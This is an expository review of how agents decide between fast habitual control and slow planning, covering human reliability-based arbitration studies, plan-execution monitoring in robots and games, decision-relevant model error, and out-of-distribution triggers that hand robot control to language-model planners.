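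A planner with a wrong map will work out wrong routes, so evidence that the map is wrong is also a reason to rely less on the planner. But the error keeps lowering the planner's score until newer transitions replace it, even if the driver corrected her map the moment she saw the barrier. In that case, the model temporarily gives less weight to a planner whose map already includes the closure, and more to stored values that may not reflect it.

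Noise makes the problem worse. Suppose a planner has correctly learned that two situations are equally likely to follow an action. Its model cannot improve, but its state prediction error is still 0.5 every time. If the tolerance is below 0.5, all of the last eight transitions count as failures, and the planner's score is 0.1. In the earlier example, where the cached system's reliability was 0.3 and the planner's was 0.7, lowering the planner's reliability to 0.1 would by itself reduce the weight on planning from 0.80 to 0.37, although the cached values are as poor as before.

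Kim and colleagues' participants could not have known the probabilities so exactly, because nobody told them what these were and the unpredictable blocks lasted only five to seven trials. The experiment therefore can't show whether people stopped trusting their plans because the world was random or because they didn't know how it currently worked. The fitted weights are also weak evidence that people planned less in those blocks, since the model's equations already assume that state prediction errors reduce planning. Ding later collected measures of choice that don't depend on the model, and these are better evidence.

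In Kim and colleagues' simulations, an agent that only planned chose better than one that only used cached values, whether or not the transitions were predictable. The arbiter therefore reduced planning when planning was still the more accurate method. But when the odds are even, no choice can make a desired situation more than 50% likely, which limits what planning can gain. Kim and colleagues suggest that people return to cached values when the gain from planning no longer justifies the effort. That may be a sensible policy, but neither running score measures that gain.

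An arbiter that registers the planner's errors too strongly could also favour habit when it shouldn't. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* applies the 2014 model to obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people repeat actions they may not want to perform. In a separate group with strong obsessive-compulsive tendencies, Ding links a bias towards cached values to unusually strong signals of the planner's reward prediction errors in the anterior cingulate cortex. Other research connects this region with monitoring errors.

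### Replications and a larger test

Heo, Sung and Lee (2021), in *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning*, gave the 2014 task to 63 people and scanned 28 of them. They again found the signal for the more reliable system in the inferior lateral prefrontal and frontopolar cortex. People with more symptoms of depression earned less and chose the best option less often, and there were signs of disrupted arbitration in those regions. The best-fitting model gave each system its own learning rate and let the balance between the systems affect how consistently people chose the higher-valued action. But all five models they compared used reliability to divide control, so the result doesn't show that reliability explains behaviour better than some other principle.

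The task also works with pain in place of money. In *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2018) asked 15 people to make choices that led to between zero and four electric shocks. Participants planned more when avoiding the shocks depended on a colour rule that changed from trial to trial, and the running-score model described their choices well. As uncertainty changed, they switched between the systems more readily than the earlier participants, who had played for money. But this small group was tested outside the scanner and the earlier group inside it, so pain may not be the only reason for the difference.

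Ding's test was much larger, with 452 people in a first online sample and 226 in a second. On each trial, people chose one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flew to its own planet, but 30% of the time it went to the other ship's planet. After landing, people found either a gem or a worthless rock. As in Simon and Daw's experiment, choices after unusual transitions distinguish caching from planning. When a ship finds a gem on its less usual planet, someone relying on cached values would tend to choose the same ship again, while a planner would choose the other ship, which usually flies to that planet. Ding used this difference to measure planning directly from people's choices.

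The experiment varied three kinds of prediction error. Larger, more variable gems increased the cached system's reward prediction errors. Making the landing pad on each planet harder to predict increased the state prediction errors. In one session, the chance of a gem depended on where the ship landed. In the other, it depended only on which ship the person had chosen, which made reasoning about destinations misleading and increased the planner's reward prediction errors. Ding tested each effect with the direct measure of planning, a regression on people's choices, and weights from a fitted learning model.

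| Condition expected to increase planning | Significant results, first sample | Significant results, second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Large reward prediction errors in the cached system | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Small state prediction errors | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Small reward prediction errors in the planner | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Every result was in the predicted direction, but the state prediction error, which is the planner's only score in the 2014 model, had the weakest effect. Ding suggests this was because the landing pad didn't matter, since both pads on a planet were equally likely to yield a gem. If so, people may discount surprises that make no difference to their choices, whereas the model counts all of them.

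The stronger effects have other possible explanations. Larger gems raised the stakes, which could make people try harder, although planning earned no more than caching in this task. Everyone in the first sample also did the session that suited planning second, so practice may explain part of the difference between the sessions. And an agent that plans whenever planning is more useful would behave like one that tracks the planner's reward prediction errors. In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) report two experiments in which people planned more when planning made their choices more accurate, and propose that the brain compares the benefits and costs of each system in the task at hand.

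Ding also looked for evidence of Keramati and colleagues' proposed rule that planning should increase when two options have nearly equal cached values. On the direct measure, planning didn't increase in either sample. But people earned the same by planning as by caching, so they had little reason to change how much they planned. Ding treats the result as inconclusive and calls for experiments designed to test the rule.

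### Whether there are two systems to score

The scheme assumes that a cached system and a planner make separate predictions, but some evidence suggests that the brain mixes them. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) scanned people performing the task on which Ding's spaceship task is based. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that responds to unexpected reward, reflected both cached and planned predictions, in about the same proportions as people's choices did. The researchers had expected it to reflect only the cached system's errors. If the brain computes a single blended error, an arbiter could not use that signal to tell which system had made the mistake.

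Critics have since questioned whether people use cached values in such tasks at all, because other strategies can produce the same pattern of choices. In reply, Ding used brain scans of people playing the spaceship game. Ding sorted 179 participants by their choices and reaction times, and found that 33 mostly used cached values, 44 mostly planned, 40 did both, and 62 fit none of these groups. Excluding those 62, Ding found activity matching the cached system's reward prediction errors in the right caudate, and activity matching the planner's in the left ventral striatum.

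This supports the existence of a cached system, but only partly separates it from the planner. The area in the caudate responded more strongly to the cached system's errors than to the planner's, while the ventral striatum did not reliably respond more strongly to the planner's. The 62 unclassified people, more than a third of the participants, are also a problem for the model because they may have been using a strategy that neither score describes.

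### Whether the arbiter saves any planning

In the 2014 model, the agent can update its scores without simulating future steps. To find the state prediction error, it looks up the probability it had given to the transition that happened. It must still keep its model of the world up to date, but in principle it could monitor the planner's reliability while the planner is switched off.

The fitted models never switch the planner off. They add together planned and cached values at every choice, so the planner has to keep running however small its weight. With A = 2 and B = 4, that weight can't settle below about 0.035, even if the cached system is perfectly reliable and the planner's score is zero. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They kept the planned values in the model throughout because they saw no sign in people's behaviour that the cached system had taken complete control.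 They suspect that the planner does eventually shut down outside the laboratory, where conditions change more slowly.

The brain scans don't show the planner shutting down either. Lee and colleagues found that when planning had more control, the connection between the arbitration regions and the areas that carry cached values changed in a way that suggests inhibition. Reviewing research on learning and reward, O'Doherty and colleagues infer that the cached system is the default and that the brain suppresses it to let the planner take over. But suppressing cached values saves very little effort, since they take almost no computation. To save effort, the arbiter would have to stop the planner's search when the cached system is in control, and these studies found no similar link between the arbitration regions and the areas that carry planned values.

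A modified arbiter could reduce the amount of planning. It could skip planning whenever P fell below some cutoff, which would turn the weight into a trigger. Or it could treat P as a probability and plan on only that share of trials, so that a weight of 0.32 would avoid about two thirds of the searches. But Ding found the most consistent effects for the planner's reward prediction errors. To compute such an error, the agent needs to know what reward the planner expected, which requires working out at least part of the plan. An arbiter that relied on this signal would therefore get no new evidence about the planner on trials when it didn't plan.

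## Following a plan until its predictions fail

A running reliability score pools all of a system's recent predictions. An agent that already has a plan can make a narrower check, because simulating the plan also produces a forecast of the situation that should follow each action. The agent stores these forecasts with the plan and, after each action, compares the forecast with what it observes. It continues if the two match and replans if they don't.

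The fast mode here is following a finished plan, not choosing by cached values. Suppose the driver has picked the best of the 1,024 routes through ten junctions. As long as she keeps arriving where she expected to, she doesn't have to reconsider the other 1,023. This saves effort if comparing her location with the predicted one takes much less computation than searching the routes again, and if most of her predictions come true.

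### From robot plans to changing goals

Robotics researchers were using this loop by the early 1970s. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, describes PLANEX1, a program that carried out plans for a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. A separate program, STRIPS, made the plans. It described each action by its preconditions, which must be true before the robot can act, and by its effects. From these descriptions PLANEX1 worked backwards from the goal to find the facts that the rest of the plan depended on at each point:

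facts needed before a step = the step's preconditions + (facts needed after the step − facts the step makes true)

Before every action, PLANEX1 tested these sets of facts, starting with the set for the completed task. If that set was true, it stopped. Otherwise it carried out the latest step whose set was true. It could therefore skip steps whose results were already in place and repeat steps that had failed. It called STRIPS for a new plan only if none of the sets was true.

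Fikes works through a hypothetical example in which the robot has to push three boxes together using a map that contains errors. The robot bumps into a box that isn't on the map. The collision is unexpected, but it changes no fact that the plan needs, so PLANEX1 repeats the same step and the robot steers around the box. The robot then finds two of the three boxes already side by side, and PLANEX1 skips the step of pushing them together. Finally the robot reaches a door that the map shows as open and finds it closed. Now none of the sets is true, so STRIPS makes a new plan that uses two other doors. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) report a similar event with the real robot. When it found a box blocking the door to its target room, PLANEX sent it through a fourth room by filling in the same general plan with different doors.

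A theorem-proving program had to check each fact, which could be so slow that Fikes rearranged the facts in a table to avoid testing any of them twice. PLANEX1 also tested facts against the robot's map, so it could not react to the closed door until the robot had seen the door and corrected the map. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes a later planner that also monitors execution and replans, but it assumes that new information arrives as logical statements. A robot with a camera has to produce those statements from its images before it can compare them with the plan's predictions.

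A plan can also remain workable when it is no longer the best one. If someone opens a shortcut, every fact that PLANEX1 tests may still be true, in which case the robot will take the long way round. Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, therefore monitor whether the plan is still optimal. They also say that the usual practice of replanning after any discrepancy is often unnecessary.

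In all these systems the goal stays the same. Goal-driven autonomy, summarized in *A Review on Learning Planning Action Models for Socio-Communicative HRI* (Arora, Fiorino and colleagues, 2016), lets a mismatch change the goal as well. The agent tries to explain the mismatch and may then adopt a new goal. *Self Monitoring Goal Driven Autonomy Agents* gives the example of a naval convoy whose escort meets an unknown vessel. The agent might abandon the delivery and return to port, or hold the convoy while escorts identify the vessel. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, built such an agent, ARTUE, and found that its planning, explanation and goal-management components each improved its performance in a Navy training simulation. A mismatch prompts such an agent to start thinking, but the agent still has to decide what the mismatch means and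 what to do about it.

### A game-playing agent with a danger radius

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built an agent called EMPA that learns the rules of simple video games and plans by simulating them. Each plan is a list of actions together with the game state that should follow each one. After every action, EMPA plans again in either of two cases:

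- its own position is not as predicted;
- it is within three squares of a dangerous object whose position is not as predicted.

In one of the games, a character called George chases citizens and kills the player on contact. EMPA keeps its plan if George turns unexpectedly six squares away, but replans if he does so two squares away. It ignores a citizen who moves unexpectedly unless the citizen gets in its way. In a game with several randomly moving objects, a monitor that compared the whole screen with the forecast would start a new search at almost every step. A long-term search can examine up to 1,000 imagined states, and this limit doubles after repeated failures, so ignoring harmless prediction errors can save a lot of computation.

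The trigger works only if the agent's model is already fairly good. An agent that starts moving before it knows how objects behave will mispredict immediately and replan constantly. EMPA therefore waits 15 steps at the start of a new game, and five at the start of a new level, to watch how things move. A separate controller selects deeper searches when the game is stable and shallower ones when it is changing quickly.

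Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. They measured learning efficiency as

(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

so a player who finished four of five levels in 800 steps would score 0.004. EMPA's efficiency was between a tenth of and ten times that of people on 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people on about two thirds of them. A standard deep-learning agent that doesn't plan was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games.

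These results show that an agent with this trigger can play well, but not how much the trigger contributes. The researchers removed parts of EMPA's exploration and planning to measure each part's contribution, but never removed the monitor or replaced it with replanning at every step. The efficiency measure also counts moves in the game, not computation. The planner could run for up to 24 hours on each game, so the scores don't show how much computation the trigger saved.

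### A driver model that adds up surprise

EMPA reacts to a single mismatch. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, propose that drivers accumulate evidence against their current plan and replace it once there is enough. Active inference is a theory on which agents act to bring about the observations they expect and prefer. The simulated driver keeps a plan covering the next six seconds, in 30 steps of a fifth of a second. At each step it updates a total, E:

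E(t) = E(t−1) + λ × surprise(t)

where λ sets how fast surprise adds up. If E is below 1, the driver keeps the plan and adds one more action at the end. If E reaches 1, the driver searches for a completely new plan. With λ = 0.2, a short sequence might run as follows:

| Step | Surprise | Amount added | E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Extend the plan |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Extend the plan |
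| 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Extend the plan |
| 4 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Replan fully |

A single surprise of 5 would trigger replanning at once. But E never decays, so a surprise of 0.05 at every step would also trigger it after 100 steps, or 20 seconds. Schumann and colleagues mention decay as a possible addition. The numbers in the table are illustrative. In the model, λ is about 0.0000011 and the surprises are much larger, since a predicted collision at 10 metres per second scores −10,000.

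The model's surprise isn't the gap between what the driver predicted and what happened. It is the gap between the best possible outcome and the outcome the driver now expects from the current plan:

surprise = highest possible preference score − expected preference score of the current plan

The simulated driver prefers to keep its speed, stay in its lane, avoid harsh braking and steering, keep a safe distance and not crash. Surprise is measured against these preferences, so it is high when the driver correctly foresees a crash, and a balloon drifting unexpectedly over the verge does not raise it.

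This signal takes more computation than EMPA's comparison of positions, because at every step the model simulates 75 possible futures for the other car and scores the current plan against them. Deciding whether to replan therefore requires some planning itself, and the model postpones only the search for a new plan.

Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two kinds of emergency and then tested it on a third. In the first, the car ahead brakes suddenly. In one simulated run, the driver noticed the braking after 0.6 seconds, reached the threshold 0.6 seconds later, and began to slow down after another 0.2 seconds, the time needed to move a foot between the pedals. Across 896 simulations, response times were longer when the gap between the cars was larger, much as they are in people.

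In the second emergency, an oncoming car crossed into the driver's lane. Like most of the people in a driving simulator, the model usually avoided a collision when the car crossed at a steep angle or only partly entered the lane, and usually crashed when the car headed straight for the driver. In the third emergency, which was new to the model, a car at an intersection turned into the driver's path without giving way. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of the 26 people in each version of the test.

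The researchers tested what the accumulation contributed by removing it, so that the simulated driver replanned at every step. The driver then reacted much faster than people do, which prevented every collision at the intersection when the turning car hadn't stopped first. But when the oncoming car only partly entered the lane, the driver now crashed in most runs. It braked before it could tell which way to steer, came to a stop, and could no longer move aside. Waiting for more evidence can therefore improve a decision as well as save effort. However, the researchers chose the model's settings to match human behaviour, not to minimise crashes, so the experiment doesn't show how long a driver should wait.

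### Errors that matter for the decision

Both triggers depend on someone's judgement about what is important. EMPA learns which objects are dangerous, but its designers decided that danger should count and set the radius at three squares. They report that a larger radius would also work but would make EMPA replan more often. Schumann and colleagues chose what the simulated driver prefers and how strongly, and even small changes to the collision penalty made the model fit human behaviour much worse.

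In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) measured how much it matters which parts of a situation a model predicts wrongly. In their simulated world, an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid. Twelve numbers describe each situation. Six affect the decision: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe colours and moving objects that make no difference. The researchers added controlled amounts of noise to a perfect model's predictions of each group, and used the same planner with every model.

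They then compared two measures. Total error averages the squared prediction errors over all 12 numbers and ten steps into the future. Decision-relevant error has the same form but gives weight only to the six numbers that matter:

decision-relevant error = average over steps of Σ wⱼ × (predicted valueⱼ − actual valueⱼ)²

where wⱼ is the weight on number j, and is zero for anything irrelevant.

| Model | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
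|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise on irrelevant numbers | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise mostly on relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |

The two noisy models have almost the same total error, but one succeeds as often as the perfect model and the other fails most of the time. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with decision-relevant error. A correlation of −1 would mean that success always falls as error rises.

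Which information is relevant also depends on the task. In a second version, one of the colours indicated which of two goals was safe. Success fell from 97% to 82% with a model that had noise on that colour, but stayed at 97% with another model whose total error was slightly higher.

The study rated models in advance and didn't test a trigger, but its setting shows how monitoring total error would fail. Suppose the agent replans whenever the squared error averaged over all 12 numbers exceeds 0.05, and each position coordinate runs from 0 to 1 across the grid. If an irrelevant object appears 0.9 away from its predicted position along one axis, the average is 0.81/12, or 0.068, so the agent replans unnecessarily. If the key is one cell from where the agent predicted, an error of about 0.14, the average is only 0.0017, so the agent doesn't replan and goes to the wrong cell.

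Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this, because one of the irrelevant objects jumps to a random position at every step. Even if the agent always predicts the centre of the grid, which is the best possible guess, that object alone would trigger replanning on more than nine steps in ten at any threshold low enough to detect the misplaced key. The agent needs to give the key more weight than the object, and changing the threshold can't do that.

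The right weights are hard to find outside a purpose-built task. Wang and colleagues knew which numbers mattered because they had designed the task, and their attempt to estimate the weights from data failed. Even with correct weights, an average error can hide a crucial mistake. One model was trained on random movements that included so few examples of picking up the key that it never learned to predict the result. Its average errors were small, but it never completed the task. Among the seven models that learned from data, neither measure reliably ranked the models by success.

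PLANEX1 did not have to estimate weights because its plan listed the facts that the plan depended on. This works when someone has written out the preconditions of every action and the only question is whether the plan can still succeed.

### When the failed prediction comes too late

An agent learns that a prediction has failed only after acting, but it can often recover. Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer (2017), in *The detour problem in a stochastic environment*, had people learn their way around a grid with hidden obstacles and penalties, then blocked the best path on about a third of the test trials. Participants found out only by trying that path. Each ordinary move took one point from their score and reaching the goal earned 100, so a few wasted steps mattered little. People could work out a detour, and models that planned with a learned map explained their choices on these trials better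 than simple rules of thumb did.

A driver may not have time to carry out a new plan. In one of Schumann and colleagues' simulations, an oncoming car headed straight for the driver, and the model replanned at 4.0, 4.6, 5.0 and 5.4 seconds before crashing at 5.8. At first, its predictions of the other car's path were too uncertain for it to find a safe way out, and it predicted that the car would return to its own lane. By the third replan, a collision was almost unavoidable. The model had replanned in response to a predicted crash, well before the impact, so looking ahead doesn't guarantee enough warning. Limited planning also contributed. When the researchers had the model evaluate ten times as many plans, its collision rate in this scenario fell from 82% to 52%.

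An agent can gain time by checking facts before it needs them. The driver could look up whether the bridge is open while she still has several exits to choose from. Boutilier, in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, points out that such checks can reveal a problem long before it affects the plan, but monitoring generally takes resources and some failures hardly matter. He therefore treats the choice of what to monitor as a decision problem and solves it approximately. The warning comes earlier, but the agent or its designer again has to work out which checks are worth making.

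## Recognising unfamiliar inputs and handing them to a slower planner

Unlike a failed prediction, an unfamiliar input can warn an agent before it acts. If a drone has never seen anything like the scene below it, its usual behaviour may be wrong there. Many robots with learned controllers therefore check each observation as it arrives, in four steps:

1. A neural network encodes the observation as an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar observations.
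2. The system scores how far this embedding lies from those of stored examples, or how much several models disagree about the observation.
3. It compares the score with a threshold.
4. If the score is below the threshold, the fast controller carries on. If it is above, a slower reasoner starts or the robot switches to a safe fallback, such as hovering.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, separate the conditions that engineers designed a system for from the conditions its model has learned to handle. An input can be unfamiliar relative to either. In the paper's example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars, a Chinese sign lies outside the design conditions. A rare European sign lies inside them, but the model may have seen too few images to learn it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign because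 of how engineers set up its training. In that last case, distance from stored examples gives no warning, because the examples include the sign even though the model can't handle it.

### Two ways to score unfamiliarity

The simplest score looks for the most similar stored example. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, define it as

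score(e) = −max cos(e, eᵢ)

where e is the new embedding, eᵢ is a stored one, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so a higher score means a less familiar input.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the stored examples are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). A new observation at (0.6, 0.8) has cosines of 0.6 and 0.96 with them, so its score, the negative of the larger cosine, is −0.96. Another at (−0.6, 0.8) has cosines of −0.6 and 0, so its score is 0. With a threshold of −0.9, the first observation counts as familiar and the second starts the slow mode. Sinha and colleagues set the threshold by scoring each stored example against all the others and, in most of their tests, taking the 95th percentile of those scores. About one ordinary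 observation in 20 will then cause a false alarm. Other calibration methods give statistical guarantees on that rate.

The alternative is to run several models on the same input and measure how much they disagree:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread over the possibilities. Suppose two models each give probabilities for turning left or right. If both give 50/50, every entropy in the formula is 0.69 (using natural logarithms) and the disagreement is zero. If one gives left a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, their average is still 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69, but each model's own entropy is only 0.33, so the disagreement is about 0.37. The formula therefore excludes a choice that every model rates as evenly balanced, which Labiosa and Hanna's score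 could not do.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a version of this formula with another kind of entropy, which can be calculated exactly for continuous predictions. Its models predict the situation that will follow an action, so the robot can score an action before taking it, which a nearest-neighbour check on the current scene can't do.

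### Keeping options open while a language model thinks

Either score can show that a scene is new, but not whether that matters. A keyboard near a drone's landing pad and a second drone parked on the pad are both unusual, but only the parked drone is a reason to land elsewhere. In AESOP, built by Sinha and colleagues, a fast embedding check finds unusual scenes and a language model then judges whether they are dangerous. The drawback is delay, since GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average to reason through a scene, and a drone flying at 2.5 metres per second covers nearly eight metres in that time.

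AESOP deals with this in its path planner. At every time step, the planner computes a path to the goal and several recovery paths, each ending in a safe region such as a field or a car park. The recovery paths must be identical for the first K seconds, where K is an upper estimate of how long the language model will take. When the embedding check raises an alarm, the drone follows this shared stretch, so it can still reach whichever region the language model picks. The drone usually slows down, though no rule requires it, because a slower drone can keep more options open. The driver does something similar if she sees flashing lights ahead and stays in a lane from which she can take either of two exits.

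Sinha and colleagues proved that the drone will reach the chosen region within the planner's time horizon if a recovery path exists at the start, the language model answers within K, and the planner's model of the drone's motion is accurate. They also simulated 500 flights in which something dangerous appeared. A planner that started looking for a recovery path only after the language model answered reached the chosen region in 15% of flights. A second planner kept recovery paths ready but continued towards its goal while waiting for the answer, and succeeded in 23%. AESOP succeeded in every flight. These figures count arrivals at the region the language model chose, whether or not it was a good choice.

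In tests with a real drone, the keyboard triggered the check, and the drone slowed down until the language model classified the keyboard as harmless. The false alarm took a few seconds and one query. When another drone was on the landing box, AESOP sent the drone to a second box, and when both boxes were occupied, it had the drone hover in a holding area.

The fast check was also better than the slow model at recognising unusual scenes. Given text descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, an embedding model with 110 million parameters correctly classified 93% of scenes as ordinary or anomalous. GPT-4 classified 86% correctly, even when it reasoned step by step. The comparison is uneven because only the embedding check had access to the taxi's past observations, but the ability to compare new scenes with those observations is also the reason for using such a check.

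The accuracy of an embedding check depends on what the embedding represents. In a driving simulator, a check on image embeddings raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary scenes when the stored examples included ordinary drives along the same roads. Without those drives the rate rose to 57%, since new scenery also looks unfamiliar. A check on written lists of the objects in view was less sensitive to scenery, with false alarms rising only from 5% to 19%. But its best accuracy fell from 94% to 70% when an object detector wrote the lists. The detector sometimes left out the anomaly or described an ordinary stop sign as a picture of one.

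### Reasoning before the alarm, or after the damage

AESOP's engineers had to choose the recovery regions by hand. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, which uses a model that interprets images to find these regions before anything goes wrong. During normal flight, this model marks possible landing sites in the camera image. Another model lists ways the robot could come to harm, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature", and the system stores an embedding of each phrase.

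FORTRESS relies on a separate monitor to raise the alarm. It then plans a path to one of the stored sites, and treats a point on the way as unsafe if, for any phrase on the list,

1 − cos(description of what is near the point, phrase) < Δ

where Δ is a limit that most descriptions of safe scenes exceed. A ladder passes this test, but a person on a ladder is too close to "Worker Injury". The test measures closeness to known kinds of danger, so a strange but harmless object doesn't block a path.

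Ganai and colleagues compared this test with asking reasoning models about each scene as it arose. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of dangerous scenes and the share of safe scenes that a method classifies correctly. With the best embedding model for each task, FORTRESS scored 0.97 on descriptions for an autonomous boat, 0.90 for a road vehicle and 0.90 for a walking robot, compared with 0.83, 0.86 and 0.87 for the best reasoning model on each. But no single embedding model was best on all three tasks. The one that scored 0.97 for the boat scored only 0.73 for the walking robot, well below the best reasoning model's 0.87, so an engineer would need test data to choose one.

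Preparing in advance shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation, because the slow models now run even on flights where nothing happens. Like any cached value, a prepared answer can also be out of date by the time it is used. FORTRESS can reject a marked roof if people have since walked onto it, but it can't divert to a roof the model never marked, and a danger unlike any on the list may pass the test.

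Ravie, Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Fool Me Twice*, object that listing dangers in advance makes robots too cautious. When they queried a model every four seconds during a 40-second run, it named 30 to 40 possible hazards, of which one was real. Their own drone queries a model only after something pushes it off course by more than a threshold. The model receives the camera image and a description of the drift, and names the likely cause, such as a fan. The system stores the fan's embedding with an estimate of how strongly and how far it disturbs the drone. The next time a fan comes into view, the drone recognises it and plans around it without another query.

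In a simulated warehouse with fans, vents and windows, this drone survived 81.8% of runs. A version that listed hazards in advance, modelled on FORTRESS and a similar system, survived 59.1%, and one that only avoided solid obstacles survived 40.9%. The approach uses a failed prediction as the trigger the first time the drone meets a hazard, and recognition as the trigger after that. It suits hazards that have a visible cause and that a robot can survive once.

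### How much the check and the slow mode take

The table gives the delays that three groups measured. The groups used different computers, from a small board on a drone to a data-centre processor, so the delays can be compared only by order of magnitude, not to decide which design is fastest. *Foresight* (2026) describes a failure detector for robot arms that runs a large predictive model on the camera images.

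| System | Operation | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| AESOP | Fast check: list objects and embed the list | 0.053 s |
| AESOP | Slow judgement by GPT-3.5 | 3.10 s |
| AESOP | Slow judgement by GPT-4 | 18.88 s |
| FORTRESS | In advance: mark landing sites | 5.82 s |
| FORTRESS | In advance: list dangers, depending on the model | 3.68–15.65 s |
| FORTRESS | After the alarm: test for danger | 0.011 s |
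| FORTRESS | After the alarm: plan a path | 1.28 s |
| *Foresight* | Fast check: extract features from images | 0.183 s |
| *Foresight* | Fast check: compute the score from the features | under 0.001 s |

In AESOP, the check for unfamiliar inputs is more than 350 times faster than GPT-4. In *Foresight*, nearly all of the time goes into extracting features, a step that a detector can avoid by reusing features the robot's controller has already computed. The unfamiliarity signal is a by-product of acting only when the detector reuses those features. Otherwise, the robot has to run an extra model of over a billion parameters at regular intervals to decide whether to call the slower planner.

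*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that the time spent diagnosing a problem may lead to the collision that the diagnosis should prevent. The survey reports that one detector for robot arms gives a warning in under a tenth of a second. The detector's own paper, *RC-NF* (2026), also tested GPT-5 and other large models as detectors, but sampled their answers only once a second because of their delays.

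### A small planner that commits to its plans

*When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues, June 2026) applies the ensemble score to a much simpler world. Its agent, PACT, plays FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid of ice to a goal without stepping into a hole. The fast mode is a small neural network that learned by trial and error on 100 maps, none of which appeared in the tests. The slow mode is a language model with two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

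Instead of training several networks, the researchers ran one network N times on each observation, each time switching off a random fifth of its hidden units. Each run i gives a probability pᵢ(a) for every move a, and p̄(a) is the average over the runs. The uncertainty of observation o is then

U(o) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) log[pᵢ(a) / p̄(a)]

This is the disagreement formula in another form. If one run gives left a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.3, U is 0.08, compared with 0.37 in the earlier example. The threshold was 0.1, slightly above the average U of about 0.09 on a separate set of validation maps. Gavenski and colleagues treat a U above the threshold as a sign that the observation is unfamiliar, although the average alone doesn't show how often ordinary observations also score above 0.1.

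When U exceeds 0.1, the agent stops and waits for a plan, up to a time limit, after which the network takes over again. The planner, a language model, starts working at the beginning of the game, and if it finishes early, its plan replaces the network even when the network is confident. The threshold therefore determines when the agent waits for the planner, which runs regardless of U.

The language model proposes one move at a time, and a hand-written simulation works out where each move leads. The system then checks that the whole plan reaches the goal without crossing a hole, and returns any errors for the model to correct. Once a plan passes, the agent follows it to the end. If the agent slips off the path, the model guides it back to the nearest reachable point on the plan.

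The researchers compared PACT with each of its two parts alone and with two earlier methods, ASK and SayCan. ASK also consults the language model when uncertainty is high, but only for the next move. SayCan combines the model's suggestion for each move with the network's estimate of its value. The table shows average reward, which in this game is the share of attempts that reach the goal.

| Method | 6 × 6 grid | 6 × 6 grid, slippery | 8 × 8 grid |
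|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Network alone | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Language model alone | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| ASK | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| SayCan | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| *Share of PACT's moves from the language model* | 27.9% | 58.4% | 81.2% |

On the slippery grid, PACT and SayCan used the language model for almost the same share of moves (58.4% and 59.7%), yet PACT succeeded far more often. Gavenski and colleagues attribute the difference to PACT's commitment to a plan, which it can return to after a slip. Separate suggestions for each move don't add up to a route. PACT replanned 2.85 times per game on the slippery grid and about once per game on the larger one.

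The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of commitment, however, because PACT's plans had also passed a check in the simulation. The researchers also didn't vary or remove the threshold, so the results don't show how much the uncertainty signal contributed. On the largest grid, the slow mode made four moves in five, so it did more than occasionally interrupt the fast mode. An ordinary search program with a simulation of the game could also find a safe route through 64 squares almost instantly.

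### When the slow mode is out of its depth

Handing over control helps only if the slow mode is better than the fast one in the situation that triggered the handover. In FrozenLake, the slow mode, a language model, reached the goal on its own in fewer than half of its attempts, while the fast network did so in 64% to 93%. ASK, which queried the model for single moves when the network was uncertain, did slightly worse than the network alone on all three grids, although Gavenski and colleagues describe its selective queries as beneficial. PACT could use such a weak planner because the simulation rejected the planner's bad plans.

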